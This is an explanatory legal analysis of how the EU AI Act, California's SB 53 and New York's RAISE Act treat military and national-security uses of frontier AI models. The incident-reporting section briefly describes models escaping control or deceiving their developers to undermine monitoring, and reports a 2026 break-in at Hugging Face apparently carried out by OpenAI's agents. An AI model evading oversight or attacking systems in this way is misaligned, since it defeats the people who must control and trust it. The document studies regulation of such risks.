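# National-security exclusions in frontier AI safety laws: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

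## The three laws and what they require of AI developers

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it looks for severe risks in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. Typically the developer names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks unaided, sets a threshold for each, and commits to stronger safeguards once its tests show that a model has crossed one. Developers first wrote these frameworks without any statute requiring them to, and a company that departed from its own framework faced little more than criticism. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies each promised to publish one.

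Three laws now give these documents legal force. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Each law limits its reach in some way when a model's customer is an army, an intelligence service or another arm of government. To see where those limits fall, one has to know who owes which duty under the ordinary rules.

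### From company policy to statute

California enacted its law on the second attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely and to undergo annual outside audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which a California Assembly committee analysis called a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. SB 53 dropped the shutdown and audit requirements. It also dropped the duties that began before training and the penalties that rose with a model's computing cost, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

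The laws kept the frameworks that the industry had already developed. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act in a database of AI laws, includes the legislature's findings. Lawmakers observed that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. New York's legislators adopted the finding almost word for word in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

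The company still decides what its framework contains. Neither state sets the point at which a model becomes too dangerous, and neither forbids the release of a dangerous one. According to the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the December 2025 version of New York's law barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. The amendment removed both. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes the California model as one in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check their claims.

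A large developer must "comply with" the framework it has published, and failing to do so breaks state law even if nobody is harmed. The developer may loosen its rules later, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

The EU imposes similar requirements, but less directly. Its AI Act distinguishes AI systems, which are products built on models, from the models themselves, and it reserves its heaviest duties on models for the most capable class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55 requires the providers of those models (the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against attack, and report serious incidents. Article 55 does not mention a framework, which comes instead from the Code of Practice, a detailed rulebook published in July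 2025 that companies may sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework before releasing a model, applies it, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The framework is the usual way to meet the legal duty but is not strictly a legal duty itself, because a provider may decline to sign the Code and prove compliance some other way.

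### Who has to comply

Coverage under all three laws depends on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is a crude proxy for capability, but a developer can estimate it before testing anything. California and New York both define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour. Cooley points out that this later training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run stayed below it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run meant to exceed that threshold.

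The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it may argue that its model should not be classified that way.

California and New York add a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" had, together with its affiliates, annual gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write a framework. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish a basic report with each new model, report incidents, and refrain from materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk class.

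The duties apply to developers, not their customers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a business does not become subject to the developer requirements merely by buying an ordinary AI application. New York also defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a public agency that trained a frontier model for itself would not count as a frontier developer there.

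The RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State, while SB 53 has no express territorial limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes from this that SB 53 may apply outside California. Another law firm, Cooley, instead stresses that California courts generally presume that state statutes don't apply outside the state. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the disagreement matters more for companies based elsewhere.

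### What a covered developer must do

Both states list the same ten subjects that a framework must address. They include the thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the handling of incidents. Two of the subjects concern the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before extensive internal use, and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Morrison Foerster calls the two framework requirements identical. They are in substance, but a regulator could use one difference in wording. California asks how the developer "approaches" these subjects, while New York asks it to describe "in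 detail" how it "handles" them.

The state frameworks center on the term "catastrophic risk". Both legislatures define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

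The second main duty is to publish a transparency report before or when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The basic report includes information such as the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly issue with a model. In the EU, signatories to the Code send a corresponding document, the Model Report, to the AI Office before release. They publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where publication helps to reduce risk.

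The states also require reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

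Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI says its own agents likely carried out. This is probably because, under the law's definition, a break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage counts only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that points to a materially greater catastrophic risk.

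When an incident qualifies, a developer in California has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot extend the deadline by delaying its determination. In both states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York this alert does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

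Both states also require large frontier developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that other schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to it. Only New York requires a disclosure statement identifying the company's owners and contacts. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without one. Only California protects employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the act. The original RAISE Act had a similar section, but the amendment deleted it.

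| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations (presumption) | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Framework | Written, followed and sent to the AI Office under the Code of Practice | Written, followed and published | Written, followed and published |
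| Report with a new model | To the AI Office | On the developer's website | On the developer's website |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Applies from | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, through measures such as demanding information or ordering a recall, until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and large frontier developers that break it face civil penalties.

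New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer it. Infobae reports that the state opened the office's online portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register before the law takes effect. These rules are likely to change. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements by rule, and *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reported on 18 November that California had published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

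### Government customers and the four devices

Governments buy frontier models for much the same reasons as companies do. One general-purpose model can translate, summarise, search documents and write software, and few agencies could train a comparable model themselves. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Military and intelligence agencies may also want some of the capabilities that a framework treats as dangers, such as finding unknown flaws in other people's software. The developer may relax its usual restrictions for such an agency, or install the model on a classified network that its own staff cannot monitor, and the state office that receives incident reports may have no access to what happens there. Yet the model may be the same one that the public uses, under the same published framework. Whether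 the developer's legal duties still apply to the agency's use depends on how the legislature drafted the limits of its law.

The three laws set those limits in four ways. One is a scope exclusion, which takes an activity out of a law altogether. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

California and New York use the same words to exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The framework duties in both laws depend on that definition, so the exclusion keeps the duties in place but narrows what they apply to.

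Section 5(d) of SB 53 also lifts any duty under the act that "strictly conflicts" with what a frontier developer has agreed in a federal contract. The RAISE Act has no such clause.

California and New York also allow a developer to redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect the national security of the United States. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

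## What the EU AI Act's military and national-security exclusion removes

When Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes an AI system, neither its supplier nor its user owes any duty under the Act for the excluded activity, and the Act's bans do not apply. Those bans, in Article 5, cover a short list of practices such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Most of the Act's other requirements concern "high-risk" systems, which companies and authorities use for sensitive decisions in areas such as hiring, policing and migration. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must assess it against the Act's requirements before sale, register it in an EU database and report serious incidents afterwards. A public authority that uses one must assign someone to oversee it and study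 its likely effect on fundamental rights before first use, but an intelligence service that uses the same software purely for national security has none of these duties.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) has three clauses, which cover the powers of the member states, systems used exclusively for excluded purposes, and systems outside the EU. All three appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as of 30 July 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change their 2024 wording. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13. Those paragraphs deal with product-safety law and data protection.

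**National competences.** The Act does not apply "to areas outside the scope of Union law", and it does not affect the member states' powers over national security. Most of this would be true even if the Act didn't state it, because the EU has only the powers that its members have given it by treaty. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity entrusted by the Member States" adds that a government can give a national-security task to a company without bringing the task under the Act. This protection covers only work the company does on a state's behalf, not its own security projects.

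**Exclusive purposes.** The next clause has most of the practical effect. It excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, whether or not the customer pays. Putting it into service means supplying it directly to the user for first use, or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so whether a system is excluded at the moment of sale depends largely on the provider's own description of it.

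The Act does not define "use". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) interpret it broadly, as any use of a system at any point in its life after supply. The guidelines formally interpret only the bans in Article 5 but discuss the Act's exclusions in general terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

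The exclusive-purpose clause also applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". On the Commission's reading, the exclusion therefore depends only on the system's purpose, whoever operates it. A private contractor that analyses intercepted messages for an intelligence service falls outside the Act. By the same logic, an army's systems are not exempt merely because an army uses them. A defence ministry that used a commercial tool to screen applicants for civilian office jobs would struggle to argue that this purpose was military, and recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas.

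It is less clear whose military purposes the exclusion covers. The clause on competences protects the member states, but the clause on exclusive purposes is not limited to them. On its wording, it would cover a system that a company supplied in Europe to the American army. The legislators' stated reasons, which concern the member states' responsibilities and the EU's common defence policy, fit a narrower reading. No court has ruled on which reading is correct.

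**Output from abroad.** Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act applies to providers and users outside the EU if their system's output is used inside it. Without an exception, an American agency that ran its own system in Virginia and passed the results to a European intelligence service could be covered. Article 2(3) therefore also excludes systems that nobody has placed on the market or put into service in the EU, provided that people in the EU use the output exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion would not apply if the European service forwarded the results to detectives working on a drugs case. Article 2(4) might still exclude the American agency, but only if it was acting under a law-enforcement cooperation agreement with adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

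Article 2(3) has no design test, though people often paraphrase the exclusion too narrowly, as if it did. The European Commission's questions and answers, for example, describe the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed for" military, defence or national-security purposes. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does have such a test. In the copy published by Springlex (2024), it exempts products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence. A general chatbot would fail that test because its developer built it for everyone, but an army's use of the same chatbot can qualify for the AI Act's exclusion, with or without modification. This difference decides most cases involving frontier models, because governments mostly buy these models rather than build them.

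### How a system enters and leaves the exclusion

The word "exclusively" could have led to an all-or-nothing rule, under which one civilian user would bring every military user of a product back under the Act. The legislators ruled this out in recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override the articles themselves. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, has published the adopted wording, which deals with a system's purpose at supply and its purpose in use separately:

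| Purpose at supply | Purpose in use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded purposes only | An excluded purpose | The Act does not apply |
| Excluded purposes only | Civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement or public-security purpose, even temporarily | The Act applies, and the user must ensure compliance |
| Excluded and other purposes | A purpose that is not excluded | The Act applies, and the provider must ensure compliance |
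| Excluded and other purposes | An excluded purpose | The provider keeps its duties, but the Act does not cover this use |
| Civilian or law-enforcement purposes only | An excluded purpose | The Act does not cover this use |

For the final row, the words "where and in so far" in Article 2(3) support a reading in which the military use falls outside the Act but the provider's duties towards everyone else continue. Read literally, the recital's last sentence would exempt a civilian system entirely once an army used it, which would be absurd for a product with thousands of ordinary customers.

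The opening sentence of the recital, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, also lacks the word "exclusively", which the article contains. A government might argue from this that a mainly military system should qualify for the exclusion. The argument is weak, because the article's wording is stricter and the rest of the recital treats mixed purposes as falling within the Act.

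The Commission's example of a mixed, or "dual use", product is a remote facial-recognition system that a company offers for several purposes, including law enforcement and national security. The company, as provider, must make the system comply with the Act. If an intelligence agency, or a private firm working for one, uses live facial recognition to gather intelligence, that use remains outside the Act. A developer therefore cannot exempt its main product by adding a military customer. It is exempt only for a version that it supplies exclusively for excluded purposes.

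The Act's effect depends on whether a system moves into or out of military or national-security use. When an army adopts a civilian product, nobody acquires a new duty under the Act. But if a police force borrows software that a company built solely for an intelligence service, the police must ensure that it complies, and the Commission expects them to verify this before they start using it. This may well be hard, because the supplier never had to write the technical documents or run the tests that a compliance check would rely on, and it may have good reasons not to share what it has.

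However, a system that re-enters the Act may face few duties. If an army lends its image-analysis software to a flood rescue, the Act covers the software during the rescue, since humanitarian use is not an excluded purpose. Few duties follow unless that use counts as high-risk or triggers one of the Act's transparency rules.

### The dispute over how far the exclusion goes

The legislators justify the exclusion mainly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. In recital 24 they also cite the operational needs of security agencies and the national rules that already govern them. For military uses, they add that international law is the better framework for AI in the context of lethal force.

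The member states' central argument has some force. The EU cannot take over a responsibility that the treaty leaves to national governments. A public authority that filed ordinary impact assessments and incident reports for a spying tool would also risk revealing what the tool could do.

Critics accept the treaty rule but dispute how far it reaches. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice reviewed national rules requiring telecommunications companies to keep customer data for security purposes. Legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Court confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity with no private actor involved. Once a state imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies and the Court can review the state's measures.

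Article 2(3) contains no such limit and covers private suppliers and contractors as well as intelligence services. Vogiatzoglou argues that this disregards the Court's distinction and so arguably conflicts with case law that ranks above the AI Act. She traces the wording to 2021, when the member states responded to the 2020 judgment by trying to put a similar exception for public and private bodies into a proposed ePrivacy Regulation. That proposal had not become law when she wrote, but an almost identical provision ended up in the AI Act.

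The clause may not conflict with the judgment. The Court was dealing with privacy legislation that already regulated telecommunications companies, and governments wanted their surveillance rules exempted from it. In the AI Act, the EU's legislators limited the law from the start. A legislature can normally choose what to regulate, and nothing in the ruling, as Vogiatzoglou summarises it, plainly requires the EU to regulate every company that sells software to an army. Unlike the telecommunications firms, which had to obey a legal order, an AI developer signs a contract.

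However, the privacy directive in the 2020 case also excluded state security, and the Court still read that exclusion narrowly. Article 2(3) would be harder to read narrowly, because the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" leaves little room to limit it to state bodies. A court that agreed with Vogiatzoglou might have to strike down or disapply those words. A challenge would therefore need to rest on the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and would be harder to win than a dispute about interpretation.

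A narrower objection looks stronger. Even if the exclusion can validly cover private companies, a government does not have the final say on what counts as national security. The Commission quotes *Privacy International*, decided the same day as *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the Court accepted that member states define their own essential security interests but held that a national measure "cannot render EU law inapplicable" merely because the state took it to protect national security. A ministry that labelled an ordinary policing tool a national-security system could therefore expect a court to examine whether the label was justified.

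The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) all criticised the exclusion in 2024. Their main fear, as Vogiatzoglou reports it, is that governments might invoke the exclusion to deploy systems that interfere with human rights well beyond real national-security situations, for instance at borders. The lack of a common definition of national security among member states makes this easier. She cites the Pegasus affair, in which governments used commercial spyware, as a bad precedent for broad claims of national security.

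Vogiatzoglou nevertheless doubts that the exclusion will matter much in practice. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI systems alone, and a company that sells to both police and intelligence services must either comply with the Act or maintain two products. A system built solely for excluded purposes might not be profitable. She suggests the exclusion may turn out to be more of a "power play" than a rule anyone uses.

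This seems right about suppliers of ordinary dual-use products, but it leaves out the users. A supplier's compliance does not stop an intelligence service from using the product in a way that Article 5 would forbid to the police. The cost argument is also weaker for a developer that already maintains a separate version for classified customers.

Nobody yet knows how regulators will draw the boundary. The Commission wants the Act's exclusions interpreted narrowly, according to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in the European criminal-law journal eucrim. About a year after the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum found in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them. National authorities do most of the supervising, so they may draw the boundary differently until a case reaches the Court.

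### National security and public security

Most of the difficulty in applying the exclusion will come from distinguishing national security from public security. The Act excludes national-security purposes but not public-security ones, and its definition of law enforcement expressly includes "safeguarding against and preventing threats to public security".

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined national security as the primary interest in protecting the state's essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. The Court has since held that it does not cover road safety or the organisation of the courts. Those cases are easy, but public security is harder to distinguish from national security because the definitions are so similar. Vogiatzoglou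 points to an EU regulation on non-personal data, under which public security presupposes a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society, such as a threat to institutions or to the survival of the population.

The Court holds that a threat to national security differs in its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances or serious crime, which is a matter of public security. Vogiatzoglou takes this to mean that a national-security threat is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns permanent risks. She notes that nobody can apply this test in advance. A company deciding whether its product needs a conformity assessment cannot know whether the threats its customer will face in three years will be acute or permanent.

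Using a system against terrorism does not by itself put it outside the Act, even though the Court gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. Article 5 allows police to use live facial recognition in public places to prevent a terrorist attack, subject to prior authorisation and other safeguards. Those conditions would be pointless if all counter-terrorism work fell outside the Act. The exclusion therefore covers an intelligence service that tracks a terrorist network for national-security purposes, but not a police force that uses the same technology to prevent an attack.

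### One analysis tool, three agencies

Suppose a company builds an analysis tool on top of a frontier model. The tool reads messages, travel records and social-media posts, links names to one another, and ranks people by how much attention they deserve. The tool is an AI system, and the duties on the underlying model are a separate question.

The company first sells the tool only to a member state's intelligence service, for national-security work. Article 2(3) excludes both the sale and the use from the Act, so the company need not assess or register the tool. If the tool wrongly marks someone as a threat and agents detain him, nobody has to file an incident report under the Act. The Act also does not stop the service from ranking people on personality profiles alone. The exclusion still applies if the service hires the company's engineers to run the tool, because it does not depend on the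 type of entity doing the work. Human-rights law and, in some circumstances, data-protection law still apply.

Next, a border agency buys the same tool to decide which travellers and asylum applicants to examine more closely. Border control is not an excluded purpose, and the Commission treats Frontex, the EU's border agency, as covered by the Act. Because the company now supplies the tool for both excluded and non-excluded purposes, it becomes the provider of a system to which the Act applies. If the agency's task is on the Act's high-risk list, which includes certain uses in migration and border control, the company must carry out a conformity assessment, and the agency must oversee the tool, assess its effect on fundamental rights, and register its use in a part of the EU database that only supervisory authorities can see.

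The 2026 amendments postponed these high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses of this kind, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until then, the Act constrains a border agency mainly through its bans.

The border agency might also claim that some of its searches serve national security. That claim would be fair for a search for a named member of a hostile foreign network, made at the intelligence service's request. A routine ranking of everyone who arrives at an airport looks much more like a response to the general and permanent risk that the Court assigns to public security. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act could cover one of the agency's searches and not the next. Someone would have to record which searches were excluded, but Article 2(3) does not require this.

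The clearest case is a police force that then buys the tool to investigate and prevent crime. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act covers AI systems that police use for these purposes, including to prevent threats to public security. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and one forbids predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The police may use the tool to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. They may not produce a ranking based on personality profiles alone, although the AI Act does not stop the intelligence service from doing so.

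In the hardest variation, the intelligence service keeps the tool and gives the police a list of names the tool produced. If the service ran the search at the request of the police, the Act probably applies, because "law enforcement" includes activities that others carry out on a police force's behalf. If the service ran the search for its own purposes and shared the list afterwards, it is much less certain that the Act applies, because the use was for national security when it happened and the police never operated the system.

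If the tool had run outside the EU and never been supplied there, the shared list would matter more, because the police would be using the tool's output in the EU for a purpose that is not excluded. The exclusion for foreign systems would then no longer cover the tool. The Act has no matching rule for output from systems inside the EU, so, on its wording, a foreign agency that passes on names may face a stricter test than a domestic agency that does the same.

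## Whether the EU's duties on general-purpose models survive military use

The exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems and does not mention AI models. This matters to frontier developers because most of their duties under the AI Act concern models. If a company sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry, the ministry's use falls outside the Act, but the company may owe the same duties it owed before selling to the ministry.

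Those duties are in Articles 53 to 55. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who can meet them by following the Code of Practice. The Commission alone enforces these articles.

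### The argument from the text

No court has ruled on whether the exclusion applies to models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain at length who owes the model duties and when they begin, but never mention military use. They are also not binding. The argument that the duties survive a military sale therefore rests mainly on the Act's wording.

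1. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems". Recital 24 uses the same term, and so do lawyers' summaries such as the chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024).
2. A model is not an AI system. According to recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions, models are "essential components of AI systems" but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. A ministry that buys a chat product gets a system with a model inside it. A ministry that receives only the weights gets a model.
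3. Where the legislators wanted to exclude models, they named them. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models" that someone develops solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) covers research and testing on either before release. The contrast is easy to see in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), where the exemptions appear one after another.
4. The model duties depend on the provider placing the model on the EU market. A public release is enough, and no provision ends the duties because a later customer is an army.
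5. The duties continue when someone builds the model into a system. Recital 97 states that the rules for models apply "also when these models are integrated or form part of an AI system". The law firm CMS makes the same point in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*: the system and the model may have different providers, and obligations may apply at both levels.

A provider with both public and military customers therefore keeps all its duties for the model, because the exclusion exempts only the ministry's system that contains it.

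Most of this conclusion would hold even if a court read "AI systems" in Article 2(3) to include the models inside them. The exclusion would still apply only "in so far as" the purpose was exclusively military, and a model that millions of civilians use could not meet that condition as a whole. The provider would have to assess and secure its public model on either reading. The choice of reading mainly affects whether the duties also cover the military use itself. If they do, the provider must assess risks that arise there, describe the ministry's version to the AI Office and report harm that the ministry causes with it.

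The legislators probably did not forget about models when they wrote the military exclusion, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8), only a few paragraphs later, mention them explicitly. An oversight is still possible in a long text that many negotiators amended.

A better objection relies on another clause of Article 2(3), under which the Act may not "in any event" affect the member states' powers over national security. That clause is not limited to systems. It makes little difference to most of the model duties, because testing whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, for example, does not interfere with a ministry's work. A recall could interfere, and the Commission may request one. A signatory to the Code must also itself restrict or withdraw a model if it judges the risks unacceptable. If a member state's army depended on that model, its government could argue that recalling the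 army's copy interfered with national security. The obvious compromise would be to recall the model everywhere else, though the Act has no procedure for this. The American army could not use the argument, because the clause protects only the member states.

Academic writers have mostly made more general points. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) treats the Act's obligations as binding for dual-use technologies and exempts only exclusively military systems. *First Analysis of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a French legal commentary, warns that the Act may still affect defence despite the exclusion. Both fit the argument above. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, objects that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The articles do not, but recital 24 covers systems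 with both excluded and non-excluded purposes. Neither the articles nor the recital addresses a model supplied to both military and civilian customers.

### Models made or adapted for a military customer

Suppose a provider takes its public model, trains it further on defence documents, loosens its refusals and installs it on a ministry's servers. The Commission treats any further development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. On that view, the duties cover the military version. Calling it a new model would not obviously help the provider, because the Commission lists copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market.

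The position changes if the ministry does the extra training itself. The Commission treats an outsider who modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original, which is about 3.3 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 10^26. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations.

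The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present. A ministry could remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computation, so the ministry would not become a provider. The original developer would keep its duties, even though it would no longer control the model's safeguards. This may change if the developer keeps the weights and lets the ministry fine-tune the model remotely, because the Commission says control over the weights may help determine who is modifying the model.

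The hardest case for the textual argument is a model that a company trains from scratch for one ministry and sells to nobody else. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and a sale to a single customer is still a commercial supply. Read literally, the Act would require the company to publish a summary of the training data for a secret military model, while exempting the weapons system that runs on it.

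A court would probably try to avoid this result. It could find that the duties interfere with the member state's powers over national security, especially since Article 2(3) protects those powers even when a state entrusts the work to a company. Or it could extend the exclusion to the model by analogy, since the legislators' reasons for excluding military systems apply equally to a model that exists only to run them. However, the Commission wants the Act's exclusions read narrowly, and "AI systems" is a defined term.

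Whether the duties apply may also depend on the form of the contract, even for nearly identical models. If an organisation has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market, the Commission considers that organisation the provider. A ministry that commissioned a model and kept it would place nothing on the market, so perhaps nobody would have a provider's duties, though the Commission does not discuss this case. If a company instead built the model on its own account and sold it to the ministry, the company would look like an ordinary provider.

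The company could also accept that it is a provider but argue that its model poses no systemic risk, because only one ministry uses it. Article 52(2) lets providers make such arguments, but the Commission won't accept those that rest on safeguards. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as a safeguard, so this argument would probably fail too.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that commercial foundation models give adversaries new ways to attack the military systems that use them, and that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from such models. If governments did this, a larger share of military AI would run on separate military models, to which the Act's model duties apply least clearly.

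### Models from outside the EU

The Act covers a model provider wherever it is based, but only if it places its model on the EU market. A wider rule covers foreign providers whose output is used in the EU, but it applies only to AI systems (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2 Scope*). A company that trains a model solely for American agencies and supplies it only in the United States therefore has no duties under the Act's rules for models, even if one of those agencies passes the model's output to a European intelligence service.

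A model used only in-house can still fall under the Act. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A contractor that ran an unreleased model internally to identify suspects in France for a foreign intelligence client could meet this test. But the Commission probably did not have this case in mind, and a court might doubt that the model had reached the EU market in any ordinary sense.

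If an American developer already sells its model in the EU, it usually keeps its duties when a European army uses the model, because the army is one more customer. The same is true if the army downloads a model whose weights are free to the public. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

The question is harder if the model reaches the EU only inside a military product. Suppose an American contractor licenses a model in the United States, builds a battlefield-planning system on it and supplies the system to a European army. The Commission considers a model to be on the EU market once someone supplies a system containing it in the EU or puts one into service there. The model's developer then owes the duties, unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, in which case the contractor does. But here the only event that could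 bring the model into the EU market is the supply of a military system to which the Act does not apply.

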